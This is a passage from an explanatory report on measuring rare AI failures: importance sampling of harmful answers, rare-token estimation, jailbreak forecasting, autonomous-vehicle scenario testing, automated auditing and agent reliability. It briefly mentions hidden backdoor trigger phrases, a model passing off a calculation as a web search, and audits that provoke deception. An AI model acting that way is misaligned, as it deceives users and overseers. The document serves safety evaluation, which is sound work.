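The second column is very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would have at least one flag even if the model refused every time. The judge must have wrongly flagged Olmo-3's answers less often than that, since only 17.9% of the requests had a flag, but it may have made more errors on another model's answers.

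Collecting 10,000 answers to each request meant more than three million answers per model. To reduce this number, Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of the model that they had made deliberately unsafe by activation steering. They recorded the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, took the average difference, and added a multiple of it to the activity while the model was writing. The steered model gives harmful answers much more often, so they weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. A harmful answer with a one in $10^{20}$ chance under the steered model and a one in $10^{24}$ chance under the original counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer.

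Long answers make the weights unstable. If steering made each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole answer would become about 17,000 times more likely, and a few answers with unusually large weights could dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore steered only the first part of each answer and let the original model write the rest, so the probability of the rest cancels out of the ratio. They also blended the two models' probabilities for each token, so that every answer the original model could give remained possible. They tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests and used those settings for all of them.

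For most requests, 1,000 answers from the steered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$. They could check the method's estimates only for requests where plain sampling had produced a harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, they estimated a probability of $5 \times 10^{-12}$. Confirming that by plain sampling would require about 200 billion answers to expect a single harmful one.

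The steered model may also fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original usually leaks dangerous information halfway through a refusal, while the steered model complies from the first word. The blended model could still leak partway through a refusal, so the support condition holds, but 1,000 samples might not include such a leak. The estimate would then be too low for the same reason as in the billing example.

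The choice of prompt may matter more than a precise estimate for any one prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. The rewrites could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability was $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ for the original wording and 0.19 for the worst of the 25 rewrites.

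The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model cannot use the method. The experiments covered single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and to conversations, but conversations also require a model of how the user will respond, so the unknown $P$ is again a problem.

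### Breaking a rare failure into steps

Importance sampling tends to work badly when inputs have many dimensions, so Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted a 1951 technique called multi-level splitting in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). The technique treats a rare event as the last of several stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened.

Suppose testers want to know how often tiny random changes to a picture of a 7 make a classifier mislabel it. They need a score $s$ that shows how close each picture is to failing. They can use the classifier's score for the best wrong label minus its score for 7, so that the picture fails when $s$ reaches zero. If $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ are intermediate levels, and $L_0$ is $-\infty$, then

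$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

The testers make 1,000 randomly altered pictures and set the first level so that the best 10% reach it. They copy those 100 until they have 1,000 again. The copies are too similar to be useful, so the testers make many small random changes to each one, rejecting any change that takes it below the level. They then set the next level in the same way from the new pictures, and repeat until the level reaches zero. If this takes nine rounds, the failure probability is about $0.1^9$, or one in a billion.

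With 100 small changes per picture in each round, the procedure takes about 900,000 runs of the classifier. If the changes made the copies fully independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion runs to reach the same precision.

If a network never fails on the inputs in question, the rounds would never end, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a floor chosen in advance and return zero. That zero means only that the estimate was below the floor. The true failure rate could still be above it, because the procedure uses the score to search for failures. If a classifier fails only when a particular mark appears in a corner, and the score doesn't reflect this until the mark is complete, the surviving pictures will move towards other kinds of error and may never include the mark.

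Language is a worse fit than pictures because testers cannot change a word slightly, as they can when they make a pixel a little darker. It is also unclear what would count as nearly revealing another customer's balance, though testers might measure closeness by the probability the model gives to the forbidden words.

### Probabilities of a single word

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem precisely for language models. Given a model $M$, a formally specified distribution of inputs, and a yes/no property $C$ of the output, the task is to estimate the probability that $C(M(x))$ is true for an input $x$ drawn from that distribution, when this probability is too small to estimate by random sampling.

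They studied a very simple version of the problem, using models with one, two or four layers and inputs made of random tokens, such as English words or pieces of Python code, each drawn independently. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each input distribution, and they picked target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

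Two of the methods used importance sampling, choosing input tokens that made the target token more likely. The others used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation. These methods record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to it, and calculate how much of the distribution lies in the region that would produce the target token. The better of these methods splits each recorded pattern into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real patterns into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the best estimates.

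Wu and Hilton were still interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. They imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero. But treating the output as random easily gives an estimate of about one in $2^{256}$. A hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave could be equally hard to find by searching.

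Parulekar and Liu (2026) combined the two ideas in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July. They applied splitting to the model's internal activity, where small changes are possible, instead of to its text. The score is how far the target token leads or trails its strongest competitor. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. This was harder to see in the original comparison, which adjusted each method's outputs to fit the known answers, which would be unavailable in practice.

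When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, splitting did better than Wu and Hilton's older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the activation method did better because it usually overestimated. For a safety claim, overestimating may be the more useful bias.

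Splitting in activation space requires a fitted distribution of the model's internal activity. That distribution may be wrong in its tails, and some of the patterns the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The reference probabilities were also uncertain because they were measured from 4.3 billion runs. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ would appear only about four times in that many runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. Billions of runs would be far too expensive for a large commercial model, so nobody could produce such a reference for one.

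### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method for predicting failures that a test was too small to show. It uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. Two prompts that the model refused in a test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in 100, and the second is much closer to being a successful attack. If the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the test gets larger, testers can extend the trend to the number of prompts expected after release.

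The researchers convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes the shapes that the upper tail of a distribution can take. Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel tail, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score is nearly a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

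They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. They can then use the line to forecast the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed, for any $n$, by finding where $S(\psi) = 1/n$.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-6}$ and the highest reaches $10^{-4}$. The exponent then goes from −6 for the top 1 in 100 prompts to −4 for the top 1 in 1,000. Under a Gumbel tail, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts will again multiply the exponent by two-thirds.

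| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ (measured) |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A test in which no prompt succeeded more than once in 10,000 tries thus leads to a forecast that someone will find a prompt that works about one time in 15. The forecast is sensitive to the few points used to fit it. If the best of the 1,000 prompts had a success rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, a line through the same two points would give about 6% for 100,000 prompts instead of 1.7%. Using ten points reduces the sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list the sensitivity as a limitation.

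The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. To save time, they mostly calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, instead of sampling answers and judging them. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

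The average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these probabilities were so small that even errors of this size made little absolute difference. The forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

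In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the method's predictions about whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct. But this took at least a million answers. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to get the elicitation probabilities with fewer answers, and Angell and colleagues later did this.

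Even rough forecasts can be useful. A red team with a fixed budget may have to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Forecasts from small samples picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts people will send. Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who adapt or users who find new uses for a model. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six. They expect the method to extend that far because the line on the graph is only a little longer, but this works only if the tail keeps its shape. If one prompt in a million contains a phrase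 that makes the model drop its safeguards completely, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it. The ten highest scores will then all come from ordinary prompts, and the line fitted to them will not account for the phrase.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately predict the worst prompt in an unseen set. But they had split the 7,725 rewritten requests at random, so the unseen set probably consisted mostly of new wordings of requests that were also in the test. Predicting failures on new wordings is much easier than predicting failures on the requests people will make next year.

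### Failures that nobody has defined

Importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation all need a rule that separates failures from successes. In the arithmetic and single-token experiments, a program could apply the rule exactly. For open-ended answers, testers usually rely on a judge, and reweighting does not correct the judge's mistakes. As the number of samples grows, the estimate approaches the rate at which the judge flags the original model's answers, including the judge's false alarms.

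Wu and Hilton point out that even a vague property can be made formal. Testers could define "writes buggy code" as writing code that another model flags as buggy. This makes the probability well defined, but it is the probability that the other model flags a bug, which may differ from the probability that the code has one.

Testers also need the rule before they begin the estimate. Angell and colleagues could steer a model towards harmful answers because they had examples of them, and Jones and colleagues could forecast a harmful sentence because they had written it down. But some failures are hard to anticipate. Few people would have thought to look for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off a calculation as a web search, before someone had seen a model do it. Even perfect estimates of the rates of known kinds of failure would not give testers the rate of a kind they had not thought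 of.

Testers could use a broader rule, such as asking a judge whether an answer might harm anyone in any way. But a broad question usually produces more false alarms than a narrow one. The testers would also need a steered model that produced every kind of harm, or a score that rose as the model approached any kind of harm.

Plain random sampling does not have this limitation, because a person reading a conversation can object to something nobody had imagined. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no serious failures, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations contains a serious failure the reviewers would recognize.

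## Can scenarios and simulation replace miles or hours of real operation?

A team can read 3,000 random conversations in a few weeks. For a self-driving car, a random sample of real use means driving in ordinary traffic, and the worst failures are far too rare to measure with a sample of that size. In the United States in 2013, 32,719 people died on the roads over nearly three trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety relative to human drivers in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research organization.

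| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

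The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, and about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Google's fleet, one of the largest at the time, had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. A car with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Showing that a car is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

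Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure, but a low crash rate shows a low death rate only if the self-driving car's crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. The benchmark also changes over time, as the death rate for human driving fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nobody knew anything about it before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a car without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. It concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, and that the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence, as Littlewood and Strigini found for software in general.

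### From miles to scenarios

Nearly all of those miles would be uneventful, so developers prefer scenario-based testing, in which they set up situations that might cause a crash. The international standard ISO 34502 (2022) gives a framework for it, and the British specification BSI Flex 1889 (2023) gives a structured way to describe scenarios in ordinary language.

Testers begin by writing down the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive itself. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, but not in snow. They then list the situations that can arise in those conditions and describe each one in increasing detail. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail, shown here with an invented example.

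| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional: ordinary language | A car in the next lane cuts in front of the taxi |
| Abstract: a format that a computer can read | The same event, with the lanes, vehicles and order of movements encoded |
| Logical: ranges of values | Both cars travel at 20 to 50 km/h, and the gap is 3 to 30 metres |
| Concrete: one value for everything | The taxi travels at 42 km/h, the other car at 35, and the gap is 8 metres |

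Next, the testers use traffic records to estimate how often each logical scenario occurs. They run many concrete versions in a simulator and repeat some of them with a real car on a closed track or on the road. If $w_i$ is the share of all situations that belong to logical scenario $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the chance that the car fails in it, the overall chance of failure per situation is

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

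Suppose the robotaxi meets only three kinds of situation (the numbers are invented).

| Scenario | Share of situations | Chance of failure | Failures per million situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 |
| A car cuts in | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |

The total is about 2.9 failures per million situations, or about 29 per million miles if the taxi meets ten situations a mile. Testers would have to drive about 300,000 miles to see 3,000 pedestrians step out from behind vans, whereas a simulator can run all 3,000 cases in quick succession.

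The result is a failure rate only if testers also choose the speeds and gaps within each scenario in proportion to how often they occur in real driving, or reweight the results to correct for the difference. In practice, as Zhao and colleagues note, testers usually concentrate on the most dangerous values.

### What the regulators accept

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical rules under two agreements. Under one, countries accept vehicles approved elsewhere without further controls, but the United States, Canada and China have not joined it.

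The rules do not require a calculated failure rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal on a vehicle-regulation website, a manufacturer must test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, operate a safety management system, monitor its vehicles after release, and write a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough). Virtual tools must meet credibility criteria. The manufacturer must show that the system poses "no unreasonable risk", and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

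The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says the draft avoids any single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at a meeting in March, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Given Kalra and Paddock's figures, a rule that required proof by mileage would have kept every autonomous car off the road. But a manufacturer can satisfy the draft rules without anyone working out how often its cars will crash.

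### Concentrating on the critical moments

Most of a drive is harmless, even when a car cuts in. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues built a simulator that concentrates on the dangerous moments and still yields a crash rate for ordinary traffic.

The simulator starts from recordings of normal driving, which show how likely a human driver in a given position is to brake, accelerate or change lanes. Each simulated driver around the test car picks one of 33 such manoeuvres every tenth of a second. The simulated drivers follow the recorded probabilities nearly all the time, but at selected moments the simulator makes one nearby car much more likely to do something dangerous.

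Feng and colleagues then correct for this interference by importance sampling. Suppose a real driver would cut in at a given moment one time in 10,000, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. If the car cuts in and a crash follows, the crash gets a weight of 1/1,000. A second manoeuvre of the same kind in the same run would reduce the weight to a millionth. Moments when the simulator leaves the probabilities alone don't change the weight. Because the simulator interferes only rarely, the weights don't become as unstable as they do when testers steer every word of a long answer.

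A neural network learns by trial and error when to interfere, and it gets a higher reward when the estimated crash rate varies less. In ordinary training, the few useful moments would be lost among the uneventful ones. The researchers therefore deleted every moment when no crash was possible within about a second, which removed 99.3% of the data in one experiment.

On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The new method needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre drives on a three-lane highway, the reduction was smaller, about 940-fold. The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary testing would have taken more than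 20 million.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the estimates from ordinary simulation. On the two-lane highway, the two methods agreed within their margins of error. But ordinary simulation produced only about 37 crashes in 234 million runs, so the comparison could not have revealed a 10% difference.

The agreement is also not direct evidence about real roads. The simulator covers the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, which are two of the six layers in a standard description of driving conditions. It leaves out weather, temporary changes such as roadworks, and road signs and rules, so this method cannot find a crash caused by low sun blinding a car's cameras.

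### Missing scenarios and guessed frequencies

The same problem affects any list of scenarios. Suppose the robotaxi's testers left out a type of situation that makes up one in every 100,000, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, and the taxi always fails in it. This adds ten failures per million situations to the 2.9 they calculated, so the true rate is more than four times their estimate. If a share $u$ of situations is missing from the list, the true rate could exceed the calculated rate by up to $u$.

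Testers can put an upper limit on $u$, but only with data from real traffic. If they check three million situations drawn at random from that traffic and all of them are on the list, $u$ is below one in a million with 95% confidence. This is much easier than waiting for crashes, because human drivers can collect the recordings. However, those recordings would miss any situation that arises only because other people react to a driverless car.

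Wrong frequencies can distort the failure estimate as much as missing scenarios. If pedestrians step out from behind vans in 0.3% of situations instead of 0.1%, the total rises from 2.9 failures per million to 4.9. Zhao and colleagues add that the frequencies change, for instance when a city opens new roads or starts roadworks.

Their paper argues that scenario-based testing lacks the statistical foundation to answer such objections. Testers often stop when they have covered a chosen percentage of the scenarios, but that percentage depends on how finely they divide continuous quantities such as speed. Like code coverage, it also doesn't measure the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues propose instead estimating the probability of failure per random scenario, which is the $\theta$ in the formula above. They point out that driving random miles is a form of operational testing and that scenario-based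 testing resembles partition testing, which means much of the older research on software applies, including the finding that neither method is always better at exposing faults.

### Checking the simulator

A simulator may also get the car's failure rate wrong in scenarios that it does include. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing for this by comparing the simulator with a limited amount of real driving, and they illustrate the method with made-up numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated situations (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within two percentage points, but they get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated situations raises this to 91%. The testers then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 situations (2.9%), and this is just enough to meet the 95% target.

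They next run 50,000 situations in the improved simulator and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. This narrow interval applies only to the rate in the simulator. The 500 situations on the road, taken alone, are consistent with a rate from about 1.8% to 5%, and more simulated runs can't narrow that range unless there is some other reason to trust the simulator. Letting testers adjust a simulator and retest it until it passes also gives a poor simulator more chances to pass by luck, just as repeated acceptance tests do for a poor system.

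Rare failures are even harder to check. If the car fails once in 10,000 situations, 500 situations on the road will probably include no failures, so a simulator that can't reproduce the failure will seem to match the road results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that failing the comparison is good evidence of a problem, but that trusting a simulator also requires evidence about its physical models and how carefully people built it. They also note that similar failure rates can come from different failures, and that a simulator that misses real hazards is much worse than one that invents some.

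### Simulated customers

Testers of language models use similar methods. A second language model plays the user, as simulated drivers play the traffic. To test the billing assistant, they might tell the second model to act as an impatient shop owner who has lost the invoice and wants a late fee removed. Instead of a test track, they use a sandbox, a closed copy of the company's systems where the assistant can look up invented accounts without exposing real ones. The company can then write scenarios for each kind of dispute, weight the results by how often each kind occurs, and add them up.

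The simulated customer is a new source of error. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of conversations when the customer supplies all the details and in 6% when some are missing. If half of real customers leave something out but only a tenth of simulated ones do, the simulation will give a failure rate of 1.5% when the real rate is 3.5%. The assistant will appear to meet the company's 2.5% limit when it actually exceeds it. A language model playing a customer could easily leave out too little, because its developers trained it to give clear and helpful answers.

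Such errors can also build up during a conversation. A real customer who gets a confusing reply may give up, lose their temper or accept a wrong answer, and their reaction determines what the assistant must handle next. If the simulated customer patiently asks for clarification instead, the rest of the conversation will differ from the one the real customer would have had.

The company can apply Zhao and colleagues' comparison. With the rates above, it would expect about 17 or 18 failures in 500 real conversations and about 30 in 2,000 simulated ones, a large enough difference to suggest that the simulation is too easy. It would have to repeat the comparison for each important group of customers, because a simulation that is accurate on average can still be wrong for people who write in Spanish. It would also have to check the simulated tools, as Williams and colleagues' work on coding sessions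 showed.

### Models that audit models

In automated auditing, a model called the auditor also plays the user, but it tries to make the tested model misbehave. Testers give the auditor a short description of a situation, such as an employee asking an assistant to hide a loss from investors. The auditor writes the user's messages, invents the results of any tool calls, and changes its approach over several turns if the first attempt fails. A judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic's tool Petri works this way.

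The auditor resembles the dangerous drivers in Feng and colleagues' simulator, but testers have no weights to correct for its behaviour. So if 12 of 100 audits end in deception, that 12%, like a red team's results, does not estimate the rate in real use. Auditing is a very productive form of debug testing because one auditor can try thousands of situations.

In principle, testers could supply the missing weights by copying Feng and colleagues more closely. A model trained on real conversations would write most of the user's messages. At a few moments the testers would step in and choose from a short list of moves whose frequencies they had counted in real records. If 5% of customers insist after a refusal, and the testers raise this to 50%, a failure that follows the insistence counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate would be only as good as the model of the customer and the list of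 moves, and nobody has a list of the things a person can say that is comparable to the simulator's 33 driving manoeuvres.

### When nobody can list the conditions

All of these calculations depend on the first step, the description of the operating conditions. A robotaxi's operator can keep it within the listed conditions, for example by not letting it start in snow. The billing assistant can similarly pass any unlisted subject to a person. This protects the claim if the assistant reliably recognizes those subjects, which the company would have to test separately.

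A general-purpose chatbot accepts nearly any request, in any language and at any length. Zhao contrasts a vehicle's profile, which consists of probabilities within a stated domain, with a language model's, which is a shifting mixture of users, intentions, languages, conversation histories and retrieved documents. For such a model, the first step fails, so the later ones fail too. Testers can still write scenarios and run them accurately, but without a total to measure against, they can't say what share of real use those scenarios represent, as the formula requires.

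Suppose a developer writes 10,000 scenarios for its chatbot, runs each one many times, and never sees a failure. If the scenarios represent 95% of what people ask, the chatbot could still fail on as many as 5% of real requests, because the tests don't cover the rest. To check how much the scenarios cover, the developer would have to compare them with a random sample of real requests and decide whether each request is close enough to a scenario for the test to count.

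## How can the behaviour of multi-step agents be tested statistically?

An agent works through a task in steps, and each step is another chance to fail. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it call tools, such as a database or an email account, and feeds each result back to the model before the next step. Suppose the billing company now lets its assistant change accounts. To refund a late fee, the assistant might have to find the customer, open the invoice, check the policy, issue the refund and send a confirmation. A coding agent can take hundreds of steps. Researchers call the full sequence of steps, tool calls and results in one run a trajectory.

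### Why testers count runs and not steps

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes a 200-step task with probability $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$, so it fails about 18% of such tasks. To fail only 1%, it would need a failure rate of about one in 20,000 steps. Counting steps instead of tasks would not reduce the testing needed. Showing with 95% confidence that the step failure rate is that low takes about 60,000 steps without a failure, and showing that the task failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 tasks without a failure, or 59,800 steps.

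But steps are not independent, so this calculation can be badly wrong. One early error can spoil many later steps. Suppose testers inspect 100 runs of 200 steps and mark 50 of the 20,000 steps (0.25%) as wrong. The formula gives a failure rate of 39% of runs. But if all 50 wrong steps came from one run, in which the assistant opened the wrong invoice at the start, only 1% of runs failed. Agents also recover from mistakes. A coding agent that errs on 1% of its steps and repairs nine errors in ten will make at least one mistake in 87% of its 200-step runs, but will fail in only 18%.

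The calculation can also be too optimistic, because a run can fail even if each step looks right by itself. For example, the assistant might correctly read a balance and calculate a refund from it, but a payment that arrives between the two steps makes the refund wrong.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the trajectory has replaced the single output as the unit of behaviour. Whether an action is acceptable depends on what is happening around it. In one of the paper's invented examples, a planning agent proposes moving two military units. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both moves in one class and try only one of them. But one move transfers a maintenance unit, and the other takes away the unit protecting the main force an hour before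 that force is committed.

Testers run the whole task, judge the whole trajectory, and count it as one success or failure. The earlier formulas then apply, as long as the runs are independent.

### Small differences at the start

Two runs of the same task can end differently because of a trivial difference near the beginning. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems. They tested three open models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem.

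On one problem at temperature 0, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and ended with code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. Pairs of runs by one of the models typically diverged at the fifth token with ordinary sampling and at the 56th at temperature 0. The researchers expect longer tasks to vary more, but did not test this.

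Not every difference between an agent's runs matters. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models, already fairly old, 19 office tasks such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs, using simulated tools that always gave the same response to the same request. The agents called their tools in a fairly steady order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The details they gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69.

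Agents were right 90.2% of the time where they used tools in the most consistent order, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Variation in the details showed no significant link with correctness. A consistent order is therefore a useful sign of correctness when nobody has time to check the answers, but an agent can also make the same mistake every time.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, and suggested that monitoring those steps would catch most of them. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps were most of the run. The finding may not hold for an agent that makes 200 tool calls.

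### Succeeding every time

A customer who relies on an agent every week needs it to succeed repeatedly. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of agents that use tools and deal with users, introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that $k$ independent runs of the same task all succeed. If the agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $\rho_i$, pass^k is the average of $\rho_i^k$ over the tasks.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or 43%. Another agent might always succeed on half of the tasks and succeed 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is

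$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8^8 \approx 0.58.$$

If the agent always failed one task in ten and completed the rest every time, pass^8 would be 90%. Testers therefore can't convert an average success rate into pass^k unless they know how the failures are spread across tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues' results show how much real tasks vary in difficulty for an agent. The last column gives what pass^5 would have been if every task had been equally hard.

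| Model | Succeeds on one run | Succeeds at least once in five runs | Succeeds on all five | All five, if problems were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10% |

Both models solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Even so, fewer than half of the problems that DeepSWE-preview solved on a typical run were ones it could solve five times in a row.

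To estimate pass^k for a task from $N$ runs with $c$ successes, testers take the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

With eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power instead gives 33%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut gives too high an estimate on average because it can count the same run more than once.

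A perfect record over a few runs is also weak evidence of a high pass^k. Ten successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^8 of 100%, but they don't rule out a 26% failure rate. An agent with that rate would succeed eight times in a row only 9% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that pass^8 is at least 90% on a single task, testers need about 230 runs of that task without a failure.

### How many runs, and on how many tasks?

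Developers often run a benchmark once and report a gain of two or three points as progress. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent through a benchmark ten times with the same settings, and its highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of a score was typically about 1.5 points. Testers need about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point difference between two agents. For a one-point difference, they need 36 runs, or 18,000 trajectories, per agent.

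That many runs would show that one agent is better on those 500 problems, but, as with repeated prompts, they would be much weaker evidence about other problems. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks run 20 times each, the standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 results as independent would have given 2.5.

One approach adds a level above the task, called the scenario, such as retail or car insurance. An example compares the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training, on about 100 tasks in each of five scenarios. The success rate rose in all five, by an average of about nine points, including 3.9 in retail and 14.5 in banking support. If those five were a random sample of business settings, the average gain across such settings could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 points. Narrowing that range would require more scenarios, since running the same 507 tasks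 more often would hardly change it.

The averages also combined gains on some tasks with losses on others. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, though many of these changes were small enough that they could be due to chance. The probability of at least one success in five runs hardly changed, while the estimates of pass^k rose. Training apparently made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

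### Stopping a test early

Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs a team needs when it tests its agent after every change. Testers check the evidence after each run and stop once it is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method in the 1940s, and *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies it to agents.

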